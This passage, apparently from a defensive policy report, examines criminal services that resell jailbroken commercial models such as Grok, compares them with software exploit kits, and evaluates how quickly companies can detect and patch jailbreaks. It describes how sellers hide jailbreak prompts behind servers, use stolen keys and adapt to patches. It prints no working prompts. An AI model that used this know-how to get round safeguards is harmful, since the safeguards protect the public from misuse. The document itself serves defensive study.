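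SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) points out that Grok's terms forbid both jailbreaking and reselling its answers. At the time, neither Kriminal nor Grok's owner had said publicly whether anyone had acted against the accounts involved. ThreatDown thinks Kriminal is hard to remove because a dozen suppliers each see only a small part of the business. That may be too pessimistic, because customers are paying for the main model, and its supplier can withdraw it without help from the other eleven.

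Kriminal's false claim has precedents. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review by the security company Trend Micro, Ciancaglini and Sancho examined Xanthorox, which advertised its own uncensored model on its own machines for $300 a month. Their evidence strongly suggested that it passed requests to one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google. They found no models that criminals had built themselves and ran on their own dedicated machines, and concluded that most sellers at the end of 2025 were reselling jailbroken commercial models.

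WormGPT changed from a model sold without safeguards to resold jailbroken access. The 2023 original used an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, according to The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* (2025). Its creator shut it down after a journalist revealed their identity, but other sellers took over the name. Thrive (2026), an IT company summarising Cato's research, reports that one later version ran on Grok and another on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, both with instructions meant to override the safeguards.

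### Services that sell a model without safeguards

Luciferus fits the second business model, according to its seller. Researchers at the security company Sophos spotted the advert on August 24, 2026, and published their findings as *Devil's advocate?*. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes those findings. The seller offers the service as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude and claims to run a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this claim and judged, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

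Even the price is uncertain, because the forum advert lists subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the seller's website lists them under different names at about $22, $35 and $47. Sophos asked the cheapest tier for a simple piece of malware and received code with an explanation in Russian, but did not run the code. This single test supports the claim that the service will accept such requests, but it doesn't show whether the model is any good or who made it.

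Trellix described several offers of this kind. MessiahGPT gives new customers 50 free requests, then charges from $8 a month for what its seller calls a separate model, though Trellix could not confirm where the model came from. DarkGPT, a name that also appears in the 2023 study, was working and still advertising, but Trellix couldn't tell whether it was an altered model or a jailbroken commercial one. APEX AI, which costs $100 a month for one version, supposedly plans a whole attack once the customer names a target. Customers can run it on their own machines, so no outside supplier can close their account. Someone later posted a working attack program and credited APEX AI with writing it. That is slightly better evidence than an advert, but Trellix could not independently confirm all the seller's claims.

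Legal businesses sell similar access. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, reports on a startup that changes the parameters of open-weight models, including a version of GLM-5.3, so that they no longer refuse, and then hosts them. Subscriptions start at $20 a month. The company markets the service to red teams and people generating training data, and offers business customers audit logs. Because the company is open about what the models are, there is much less to verify.

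Mills also cites May 2026 tests by the *Financial Times* and the safety group Alice, in which tools stripped the safeguards from two well-known open-weight models in under ten minutes. The tests took place four months before the startup launched and concerned the general method rather than its service, but they suggest that customers are not paying for a rare skill.

The table sets the sellers' claims beside what outsiders learned.

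| Service | Advertised price | What the seller says it runs on | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kriminal | Free to $99 a month | Its own technology | Mainly Grok, with a jailbreak prompt |
| Xanthorox | $300 a month | Its own model on its own machines | Probably one or more mainstream models |
| Trim's scanner | Free for the first 50 testers | Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5 | Only Trim's account of the models |
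| Luciferus | $22 to $75 a month, with two price lists | Its own 120-billion-parameter model | Possibly Qwen; it answered a request for malware |
| MessiahGPT | From $8 a month | Its own uncensored model | Origin unknown |
| APEX AI | $100 a month for one version | Software that customers can host themselves | Some buyers showed interest; abilities only partly clear |
| Legal hosting startup | From $20 a month | Altered open-weight models | Consistent with the seller's description |

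### Who pays for the technique

Sellers often use jailbreaks that someone else found. The forums described earlier supply many prompts for free, and Trim's guide added six methods to them. A seller who copies one of these spends almost nothing on discovery. In the Storm-2139 case, the sellers didn't pay for the model either, because the owners of the stolen keys were paying for it.

Customers pay for resold jailbroken access so that they don't have to find a jailbreak, notice when it stops working or replace it. They don't risk their own accounts either, because any account the model's maker closes belongs to the seller. Kriminal also accepts cryptocurrency without checking customers' identities. Customers who buy models without safeguards pay mostly for hosting and convenience, since the underlying models are free to download but large ones need expensive hardware.

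The seller can hide the jailbreak from customers. A customer types an ordinary request, the seller's server adds the jailbreak and sends both to the model, and the customer sees only the answer. This stops customers from copying the jailbreak and leaving, and keeps it off the forums where the model's maker might look for it. Sellers of exploit kits, which package attacks on software flaws, hid their methods from customers in much the same way.

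But this secrecy often fails. Lin and colleagues worked out 52 hidden jailbreak prompts behind 54 of the free chatbots they studied. ThreatDown obtained the instructions for Kriminal's chatbot by asking it for them. The company whose model answers the requests can read the instructions directly, because the full text passes through its systems. It could also subscribe to the service, send an unusual question and search its logs for that question to identify the service's account. A gateway like OpenRouter makes this harder because it mixes criminal requests with those of legitimate customers, but the gateway could help trace them.

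A patch that blocks a whole family of jailbreaks costs the seller more than one that blocks a single prompt. Suppose a seller values their time at $50 an hour and needs 40 hours to find a broad jailbreak, which comes to $2,000. They have 100 customers paying $20 a month and give half of that revenue to the model's supplier, so they keep $1,000 a month. The jailbreak must last two months to pay for itself. A single-prompt patch might cost them $50 for an hour of rewording, while a family-level patch would cost them another $2,000 to find a new jailbreak.

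Breaking universality would cost the seller more. Suppose customers want 20 kinds of answer, and each kind now needs its own jailbreak, which takes ten hours to develop. The seller would have to spend $10,000, or ten months of income, before they could honestly promise to answer everything, and any patch could disable some of the jailbreaks. They might instead sell a narrower service, such as one that writes only phishing emails. That would still do harm, but the business would be smaller, and customers with long or unusual projects would have to look elsewhere.

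These numbers are invented, but sellers' real incomes appear to vary enough to change the result. WormGPT's $16,000 a month in 2023 would have paid for 320 hours of work at the same rate. Kriminal advertised more than 18,400 messages sent and 2,300 active users, or about eight messages each. At ten cents a message, that is $1,840, enough for 37 hours. Its income could be higher, since subscribers may have paid for messages they never sent. But if the advertised figures are accurate, one family-level patch could cost Kriminal most of what it has earned.

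Closing an account is usually a weaker response than a good patch. If stolen or resold keys really cost $4, as Trim said, a seller can replace one for less than the price of a month's subscription. Ciancaglini and Sancho see more value in closing accounts used by malware that contacts a model directly, because copies already on victims' computers stop working when the company cancels their key. A storefront's operator can restore service by changing the key on one server.

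### How much of this market is real

The advertised price of an entry-level subscription seems to have fallen, from at least $65 a month in 2023, to between €60 and €100 for the WormGPT-style services that The Record described in 2025, to between $8 and $35 for several services in 2026. Competition could have driven prices down, but sellers could equally have cut them because hardly anyone was buying. The fall in prices alone can't show which explanation is right, and nobody outside these businesses has published sales figures for the 2026 services.

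Some paid services are fraudulent. Three took the researchers' money in 2023, and other buyers reported scams involving WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD. Ciancaglini and Sancho found a site using the WormGPT name that claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, a figure they doubted. The security company Rapid7 (2026) describes many offers as short-lived, deceptive or opportunistic rebrands, though it still considers the demand real. Fraud is easier in this market because customers who pay for an illegal service and get nothing can hardly complain to the police.

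Thrive mentions a leaked WormGPT database with records of 19,000 subscribers. If accurate, this is one of the few signs of demand that don't come from adverts. But "subscriber" may include people with free accounts, so the number is better read as a count of people curious enough to register than of paying customers. The sources also disagree about what the service is. Thrive calls Kriminal the latest version of WormGPT, whereas ThreatDown treats the two as unrelated operations.

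Nearly all the recent evidence again comes from security companies, which benefit from alarm and get press coverage from names like Luciferus. Their technical findings deserve more trust than their forecasts. Anyone who visited Kriminal's website could have checked the code that ThreatDown read, and Sophos said it had low confidence in the link it drew to Qwen.

Some of the same companies also make fairly modest claims about how much criminals use these tools. In another review of criminal forums, Sophos reports that only a limited number of the people it tracks currently include generative AI in their tools for deceiving victims. This fits the academic study of criminal forums described earlier, which found little disruption. Overall, the evidence suggests a market with many brands, some working products and a modest number of regular customers.

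### Whether stronger safeguards move buyers to open-weight models

If every reseller lost access to Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, their customers could turn to models without safeguards, which are plentiful. According to SiliconANGLE, ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) counted 6,644 openly published models that their makers labelled uncensored or something similar, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Most of those downloads may have nothing to do with crime. People use such models for fiction, sexual role play and research, and automated systems can download the same file many times.

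Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, saw one attacker abandon a model that refused and switch to an uncensored version, which completed the task. Most attackers in its cases didn't need to switch, because the guarded models complied when users simply claimed to have permission. Luciferus's advert is weaker evidence that attackers switch. It appeals to customers who are tired of jailbreaks that stop working, which suggests that patches at least annoy them.

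Many criminals still prefer commercial models. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* found several criminal operations relying on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in campaigns that lasted weeks. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* concludes that most forum users would rather manipulate existing models and tools than build their own, because it is cheaper, faster and more reliable. According to Ciancaglini and Sancho, no uncensored model that people could run themselves at the end of 2025 was as powerful as the mainstream model behind Xanthorox.

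The trade in stolen Claude sessions supports the same conclusion. People paid for them in 2026 even though thousands of uncensored models were free, so buyers must have valued access to Claude more. The three apparently rule-abiding users in the Microsoft case suggest that not all of that value comes from harmful requests. Some buyers may just want a good programming assistant at a discount.

How easily criminals can replace a jailbroken model with another probably depends on the task. A small open-weight model can write a convincing phishing email, so a criminal who can no longer use Claude for that loses little. Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in well-defended software is much harder, and the choice of model could decide whether the attempt succeeds. Stronger safeguards therefore matter most for tasks where a jailbroken model is much more capable than the alternatives.

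That gain may also be temporary. ThreatDown expects models as capable as Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most tightly restricted model, to reach criminal markets within months. ThreatDown has an interest in making the threat seem urgent, and criminals who get such models may not use them well. But if open-weight models catch up on a given task, blocking jailbreaks for that task no longer denies attackers much, and a company might reasonably tolerate fewer false positives there.

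Defenders also lose evidence when an attacker moves to an open-weight model. Microsoft's case began with records of the kind that the maker of a hosted model can search, but running a downloaded model at home leaves no such records. ThreatDown argues that malicious AI use is already moving offline for this reason, but also reports that the storefronts it examined rely on legitimate technology providers. Both can be true if people with the hardware and skill run their own models and everyone else rents access. Buyers may also move to commercial models with weaker defences, which is an easier change for a reseller, who only has to replace the supplier behind the storefront.

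No one has yet measured how buyers divide between these options. OpenAI's retirement of its old models in January 2024 would have been a good opportunity because it ended three services at once, but Lin and colleagues tracked only the services, not their customers. A better test would compare activity before and after a company greatly strengthens its safeguards, using the company's own records and gateway records showing which models the same accounts try next.

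## What software exploit kits and patch timing show

Software companies have dealt with reusable attacks for about two decades, and researchers have measured those attacks more thoroughly than jailbreaks. Researchers know roughly what criminals pay for an attack, how long it stays secret and how quickly others copy it once it becomes public.

A vulnerability is a software bug that weakens security, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no published fix, named after the number of days the software's maker has known about it. An exploit kit bundles several exploits into a product that lets customers break into computers without understanding the flaws involved. Kriminal's customers similarly use a jailbreak that they never have to see.

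### Exploits for rent

*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) examines kits that attack web browsers. Typically, someone visits a legitimate website that criminals have hacked, and the page redirects the browser to a server running the kit. The kit checks which software the visitor has, tries an exploit that fits and, if it works, installs malware. The kit's author maintains the exploits, while the customer supplies the malware and finds the victims. Some services did more of the work and sold completed infections.

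Kits originally sold for a single payment. One called Phoenix cost $400 in 2009 and $2,200 by about 2011. Blackhole was the most popular kit, and its author instead rented out ready-made servers for up to $500 a month, including support and new exploits.

The researchers took about 77,000 malicious web addresses that Google had found in spring 2012 and a public list of addresses that led to two of the kits. They collected more than 10,000 malicious programs from these addresses and ran each one in isolation to see what it did. Over 47% of the websites where victims started led to a kit, and Blackhole alone accounted for 28%. Another 49% led straight to a malware file, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit was involved. The programs belonged to 32 families of malware, so many criminals with different aims were relying on a few suppliers.

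Blocking the individual web domains that hosted the exploits did little, because they lasted a median of 2.5 hours. Google's public blocklist included only 22% of them, mostly the longer-lived ones, and took a median of 17 hours to flag those. A company that blocks one jailbreak wording at a time has much the same problem. Grier and colleagues suggested that defenders try to detect the handful of kits rather than the domains, though they expected other kits to replace any that disappeared.

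### Who pays for discovery

Exploit kit authors seldom found their own exploits. An analysis of 18 exploits used by the 20 leading kits traced the crucial code in all 18 to a security researcher, a security company's blog post or an earlier espionage attack, according to Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013). Sellers of jailbroken access similarly use prompts posted free on forums.

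Rental income could pay for better exploits when free ones weren't enough. Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reports that Blackhole's author earned enough from rentals to begin buying custom exploits for a second, more expensive kit. If an exploit cost $2,000 and 50 customers rented the kit, each customer's share would be $40, and a 51st customer would add nothing to the cost of discovery.

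The best price data come from Allodi's *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017). Allodi spent about six months building a credible identity to get into a Russian cybercrime market, then analysed its adverts from July 2010 to April 2017. After excluding sellers whom members had reported as cheats, Allodi found 89 exploits for 57 different vulnerabilities, sold in 38 packages. Standalone packages cost about $3,000 on average and usually contained one exploit. The six exploit kits rented for a median of $400 for three weeks and contained a median of seven exploits. Kit rents fell over the period, although six kits are too few to say much about the trend.

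A criminal seller can sell the same exploit many times, whereas a bug bounty normally pays for it once. The median exploit in this market cost about $2,000, while most of Google's rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser were $1,000 or less at the time, so even a few repeat sales could make the criminal market more attractive. OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a universal jailbreak is far higher than these amounts, but a finder who expected to resell the jailbreak for months would still have to compare the reward with the income from those sales.

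Allodi then checked which exploits had turned up in mass attacks recorded by Symantec, an antivirus company. Of the 78 exploits that had been on the market for at least a year, 66 had. In Allodi's statistical model, exploits in a package that was twice as expensive had roughly half the odds of appearing in mass attacks, after allowing for how much discussion the package attracted and how severe the flaw was. This is only a correlation, since sellers may charge more for exploits that customers want to use sparingly against a few valuable targets.

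If the relationship is partly causal, though, a safeguard can reduce harm without stopping every attacker. Making a jailbreak more expensive to find or adapt should raise the price of using it, and fewer customers will pay $200 a month than $20.

### How long exploits stay secret

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), Bilge and Dumitras describe a study, first published in 2012, of how long attackers used flaws before anyone disclosed them. They started with publicly known vulnerabilities and used Symantec's records to identify malicious files that exploited them. They then searched the download histories of 11 million real computers for the first appearance of each file. If a file appeared before the vulnerability became public, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

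The study found 18 zero-day vulnerabilities disclosed between 2008 and 2011, including 11 not previously known to be zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. The true durations may be longer because the download records began only in February 2008. The method missed many known zero-days, such as those used in attacks through websites.

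Fifteen of the 18 vulnerabilities affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, while attackers used the other three to infect the computers of thousands or even millions of people. The Conficker worm used one of the three to infect about 370,000 machines over more than two months without being detected. Like Blackhole's share of hacked websites, this suggests that defenders should worry most about the few attacks that spread widely.

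For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analyzed more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, using data from a group of exploit developers referred to as BUSBY. Over half of the exploits were still publicly unknown. The researchers estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after its discovery, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders had typically found and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's stock within a year.

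The 6.9 years and the 312 days measure different periods. Ablon and Bogart counted from the day a researcher found the flaw, whether or not anyone used it in an attack, and their estimate allows for flaws that were still secret. Bilge and Dumitras counted from the first sign of an attack and could include only flaws that eventually became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also cautions that RAND's data are few and possibly unusual. The data show how often flaws became public, but not how often another secretive group had found the same flaws.

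Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the low overlap. The flaws may be very hard to find, or so plentiful that two people searching the same program rarely find the same one. In the second case, fixing a single flaw protects users only modestly because attackers can find another.

Companies face the same uncertainty about jailbreaks, and could reduce it by comparing what two teams find when they search a model independently. Suppose each team finds ten techniques. If five are the same, there are probably about 20 in total (10 × 10 ÷ 5), and patching each one is realistic. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100, and patching a few would hardly slow an attacker down. The calculation assumes that all techniques are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easiest ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

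### What happens after disclosure

After the software flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied became public, the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000, and between 183 and 85,000 more variants of the malicious files appeared each day. Some variants were probably the same exploit repackaged, but the researchers doubted that this could explain the whole increase. They thought it more likely that other criminals were reusing exploits that had already worked.

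A fix normally comes with information that helps attackers. The patch shows where the flaw was, and researchers often publish code that demonstrates the problem so that defenders can test their systems. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, reports from a study by the security company CrowdStrike that such research gives attackers a ready-made starting point. Installing the patch protects a user from that exploit, but a user who delays may be in more danger than before the patch was released.

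Organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, according to a report by the ratings agency Moody's described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

Attackers are now much faster than that. The table compares the older study with three newer sources. CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) uses reports from about 500,000 servers. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers figures from Rapid7, and *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) gives CrowdStrike's results for flaws with public demonstration code.

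| Source | Flaws counted | How soon attacks began |
|---|---|---|
| Bilge and Dumitras | Exploited flaws disclosed from 2008 to 2011 | 42% within 30 days |
| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day, 63% within a week, 85% within 30 days |
| Pogorelec, on Rapid7's data | Exploited flaws, third quarter of 2026 | 71% within a week |
| Cerrudo, on CrowdStrike's data | Exploited flaws with public demonstration code | 91% within 48 hours |

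The studies used different sensors, so the exact differences between their results mean little, but a second type of measurement supports the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's researchers put the average time from a patch to the first attack at 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. The average can be negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists.

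All these figures describe flaws that attackers chose to exploit, and attackers ignore most flaws. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts the share of disclosed flaws with confirmed exploitation at 0.8% in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. Such percentages are uncertain. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 published flaws and 674 newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026. It warns against dividing one number by the other, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which inflates the published count.

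A software company that treated every flaw as equally urgent would waste most of its effort. A company with a backlog of reported jailbreaks could avoid this by starting with those that work broadly and take little skill to use.

AI may shorten these times further. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is already measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. But its visible role in attacks is still limited. Townsend's *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (2026) reports that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026.

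### Removing whole classes of flaws

Defenders who fix flaws one at a time can't keep up if there are many flaws and attackers move faster than users install patches. Ablon and Bogart cite estimates of three to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, falling to between a tenth and a hundredth of that after thorough review. A program with a million lines might therefore still contain 30 to 2,000 bugs after review. Most would not be useful to an attacker, but nobody knows in advance which ones would be.

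Software makers therefore also try to address many flaws at once. Some programming languages manage memory automatically, which prevents a common type of mistake. Operating systems can move a program's data around in memory so attackers can't predict where it will be. Browsers isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, so an exploit that works in the browser gives the attacker less access. This last approach is the closest software equivalent of breaking universality. Ablon and Bogart recommend it more generally, advising defenders to assume some attacks will succeed and to design systems that contain the damage.

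The history of Java in web browsers suggests that class-wide measures can work. Java was a popular target for exploit kits, and in 2013 browsers still commonly ran Java programs on websites automatically. That year, a Java update raised the default security settings, and major browsers began blocking add-ons such as Java. These measures protected users even from Java flaws that nobody had found yet. In the market that Allodi studied, newly advertised Java exploits fell sharply after 2013.

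Other events could have contributed to the drop in Java exploits. Russian authorities arrested a prominent member of the market the same year, which may have disrupted trade. But sellers kept publishing exploits for Microsoft and Adobe software at a steady rate, so a general disruption doesn't explain the drop very well. The sample is also small, with only 15 Java exploits out of 89.

Defences that make exploits harder to write may deter sellers in the same market. Only two of the 57 vulnerabilities on sale had the highest complexity rating, which covers flaws that an attacker can exploit only by getting around extra protections or under unusual conditions. Criminals who sell to a mass market seem to avoid flaws that take this much work, but to confirm this we would need to know how many vulnerabilities outside the market had the same rating.

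Class-wide measures also have drawbacks. Blocking Java inconvenienced people who needed it for legitimate websites, much as a broad classifier blocks some harmless requests. The measures also didn't end the market, since criminals still had Microsoft and Adobe flaws to sell.

### Where jailbreaks differ

A company that hosts a model can patch it for everyone at once. Users have nothing to install, so the 87-day delay largely disappears. Attackers don't receive a copy of the patch to study, although they can send requests and see which ones the model now refuses.

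The advantage has limits. Developers can sometimes keep using an older version of a model, as they could with GPT-3.5 in 2023, and nobody can force people who have downloaded an open-weight model to update it. Also, if one company fixes a transferable jailbreak and publishes the details, every other company whose model has the same weakness is left exposed, like a software user who hasn't installed a patch. This is one reason to warn those companies privately before publishing.

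The company also sees far more of an attacker's testing than a software maker does. Someone can develop a software exploit on their own computer and keep it secret for years, but anyone testing a jailbreak on a hosted model has to send it to the company's servers. Jailbreaks of hosted models therefore may not last as long as the exploits in RAND's data. However, the company still has to recognise the jailbreak among a huge number of ordinary requests, and an attacker can first develop a transferable technique on an open-weight model, out of the company's sight.

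Fixing a weakness in a model is harder than fixing one in ordinary software. A programmer who finds the faulty line of code can often correct it, and every exploit that depended on that fault stops working on updated machines. A model has no single line to correct because its refusals come from patterns spread across billions of parameters, and training it to refuse one prompt may leave a reworded version working. After OpenAI's November 2023 update, rewording made some of the old forum prompts work again.

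Many jailbreak patches are more like antivirus signatures than software patches. A signature recognises a known malicious file, so exploit-kit sellers regularly repackage their files to avoid detection. The software flaw they exploit remains until someone fixes it. Jailbreaks may have no equivalent fix, so a company has more reason to limit how broadly techniques it hasn't seen yet can work.

Software exploits and jailbreaks also differ in how much work they take. The developers in RAND's study took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability they had already found into a working exploit. People have jailbroken some models in minutes, and when it is that easy, buyers have little reason to pay someone else for a jailbreak. If stronger safeguards mean that an expert needs several weeks to find a broad jailbreak, few people will be able to find their own, and those who can will have more to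 gain from selling it to many customers. Companies that make jailbreaks harder to find may therefore see fewer of them, but should expect a larger share of them to be for sale.

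## Patching jailbreaks after they appear

A company that hosts a model can change its safeguards for everyone at once, which makes fast patching more attractive for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for relying on fast patching. At the time, people had publicly broken some of the strongest new defences within hours of their release, and a decade of similar research on image recognition had made little progress. If no defence can stop everyone, a company could instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each type soon after it appears.

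Patching is practical because a classifier is separate from the model it protects. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but a company can retrain a classifier in under an hour. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), someone without expertise would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a chemical or biological weapon, so losing a jailbreak to a patch after a few days could stop the project. Many jailbreaks also exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for a known one may block others that nobody has reported.

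### From a report to a fix

First, the company has to learn that a jailbreak exists. Anthropic pays outsiders for reports through its bug bounty and hires firms to watch forums and black markets. It also runs classifiers on past conversations to find jailbreaks. These can be larger and slower than the classifiers that block requests, because no user is waiting for them. By February 2026, Anthropic was relying less on this monitoring. Its bounty then offered up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and had averaged more than 100 active participants a month. According to CNAS (2026), a US think tank, developers also work with government institutes that test models before release.

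Someone then has to confirm that the jailbreak works on the current system, produces usefully detailed answers and succeeds on other requests. The results help determine how urgent the jailbreak is. Anthropic considers whether the jailbreak is public, how broad and detailed its answers are, what each fix would cost and how the fix would affect legitimate users. A weak jailbreak may still deserve attention because it can be developed into a strong one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an automated system, built by government testers, that refined a less effective jailbreak into a universal one.

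The next step is to generalise from the reported jailbreak so that the patch covers more than one wording. Peng and colleagues had another language model write imitations of each observed jailbreak, aimed at different harmful requests, and added these to the training examples. They call this "jailbreak proliferation".

Anthropic has tested the same approach. It can train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but deploying it can take days longer. A company can instead add a simple filter for particular text, which is quicker to write but usually easier to evade.

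Before release, the company has to check how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks. It can test the classifier on a collection of harmless prompts and adjust how suspicious a prompt must look to be blocked. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, cautions that real users' prompts can differ a lot from such collections. A setting that blocks 0.1% of the test prompts may block quite a different share of real ones.

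Even a small false-positive rate matters because harmless requests vastly outnumber jailbreaks. If a service received a million harmless requests and 100 jailbreaks a day, a safeguard with a 0.1% false-positive rate would block 1,000 harmless requests, ten times the number of jailbreaks, and one with a 1% rate would block 10,000.

### How quickly detectors go out of date

Patching can keep up with jailbreaks only if they change slowly enough for a company to learn from old ones. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. It considered only human-written, single-message jailbreaks that worked with many different requests.

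The researchers had no access to AI companies' traffic, so they partly simulated it. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on prompts. From 188 archived copies of the site, the researchers recovered 76 suitable prompts and their vote counts over time. They then drew ten prompts for each day, assuming that half of users were newcomers, who tend to pick the prompts with the most votes, and half were experienced users, who tend to pick those gaining votes fastest.

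Another 900 or so jailbreaks, from the forum collection by Shen and colleagues, came with real dates. Piet and colleagues cleaned this collection by hand, partly because many of its prompts worked only for one story. They added a different harmful request to nearly every jailbreak and took the harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

A detector trained on the first month of data and set to block one harmless prompt in 1,000 caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the following nine months, and 94.5% in the last month. With weekly retraining, it caught 99.7%, so three in 1,000 jailbreaks got through instead of 42. The retraining needed no new human labels. Each week the detector learned from its own labels for the new prompts, and this worked as well as having people label everything.

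Even without retraining, the detector caught about 19 in 20 jailbreaks, which suggests that the public jailbreaks of 2023 were fairly similar to one another. Self-labelling also depended on having enough human-labelled data at the start. With only one week of it, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.3%, weekly retraining raised the share of jailbreaks it caught from 95.5% to 97.3%, while retraining every two months gave no improvement. When humans labelled the data for the later weeks, the detector still caught at least 99.6%.

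These results probably overstate how well retraining would work on a live service. More than three quarters of the jailbreaks are repeats of 76 prompts, so a detector trained on one in March may be tested in April on the same text with a different request attached. The researchers also treated each JailbreakChat prompt as new on the day it had the most votes. Votes measure approval rather than use, and this dating leaves out the prompt's early use, when a patch would do the most good. The people who wrote the prompts also never had to get past this detector.

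### Learning a family from one example

Peng and colleagues asked how much a company could learn from a single report. They made a changed version of each of six known jailbreak techniques, for instance by using a different encoding, to imitate an attacker adapting to a patch. They gave each defence a few successful examples of the original versions, then tested it on new attempts using both the original and changed versions. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each with a classifier checking users' prompts.

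The best of five methods retrained the classifier on the example jailbreaks and imitations of them. With one example of each technique, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the original versions and 93.6% for the changed ones. If 50 of 100 attempts had worked before, fewer than one would work afterwards with the original versions and about three with the changed ones.

Another method filtered prompts by matching patterns in their text. It cut the success of the original versions by a factor of more than 15, but it lost much more of its effect than the retrained classifier did when the technique changed. This is roughly the difference between a single-prompt patch and a family-level patch. Much of the retrained classifier's advantage came from the imitations. Without them, 12% of attacks across both versions succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers generated 1,000 imitations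 for each technique.

The retrained classifier refused harmless prompts only slightly more often. The true increase may be larger, because the researchers drew the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same collection. The models are also old now, and the researchers chose in advance how each technique would change, whereas a real attacker could study the patched system first.

Anthropic ran its own test on about 16,000 prompts that human attackers had written during earlier red teaming, which it split by date. Training the classifier on imitations of the earlier half reduced the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. False positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, though Anthropic expects that more harmless biology examples in the training data would help. The people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier,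 so the test didn't measure how they would have responded to the new one.

Patches may be much less effective once attackers respond to them. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) compares fixed attacks with attackers who revise their prompts after each refusal. A defence that stopped nearly every fixed attack failed in roughly one attempt in three when the attacker could adapt.

More recent defences try to learn continuously. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents one that detects unfamiliar prompts and learns from them. It took between two and 38 updates, with a median of two, to reach its best performance against each new wave of attacks, and it forgot little of what it had learned. *From static to adaptive* (2025) proposes storing signatures of past jailbreaks and matching new prompts against them to avoid constant retraining.

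The system in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) detected 3% of attacks when it had no stored knowledge and 80% after about 90 adversarial prompts. That is fast by the standards of software security, but if the first attacker needs only 20 answers, they could finish before the system learns to recognise the technique.

### Twelve narrow patches or one broad one

Suppose an attacker has twelve variants of one technique and releases each as soon as the company blocks the one before. If each single-prompt patch takes five days, the technique stays usable for 60 days (12 × 5). A family-level patch takes 20 days to build but blocks all twelve variants, which cuts that time to 20 days. The table changes some of these assumptions, and all its numbers are invented.

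| Situation | Exposure with single-prompt patches | Exposure with a family-level patch |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve variants, released in turn | 60 days | 20 days |
| Three variants, released in turn | 15 days | 20 days |
| Twelve variants, released together and patched in parallel | 5 days | 20 days |
| Twelve variants in turn, eight of which get past the family-level patch | 60 days | 60 days |

With these patch times, the family-level patch is better only if it blocks more than four variants that the attacker would otherwise release one after another. In the last row it blocks exactly four, so the two approaches do equally well. The first variant works for 20 days, and the company then takes another 40 days to patch the eight variants that the family-level patch missed.

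The company can also block the first variant quickly while it works on a patch for the whole family. If it blocks that variant on day 5, the attacker needs ten days to write another, and the family-level patch arrives on day 20, the technique is usable for ten days in total, the first five and the last five. If the attacker already has the next variant ready, the technique stays usable for all 20 days despite the quick patch.

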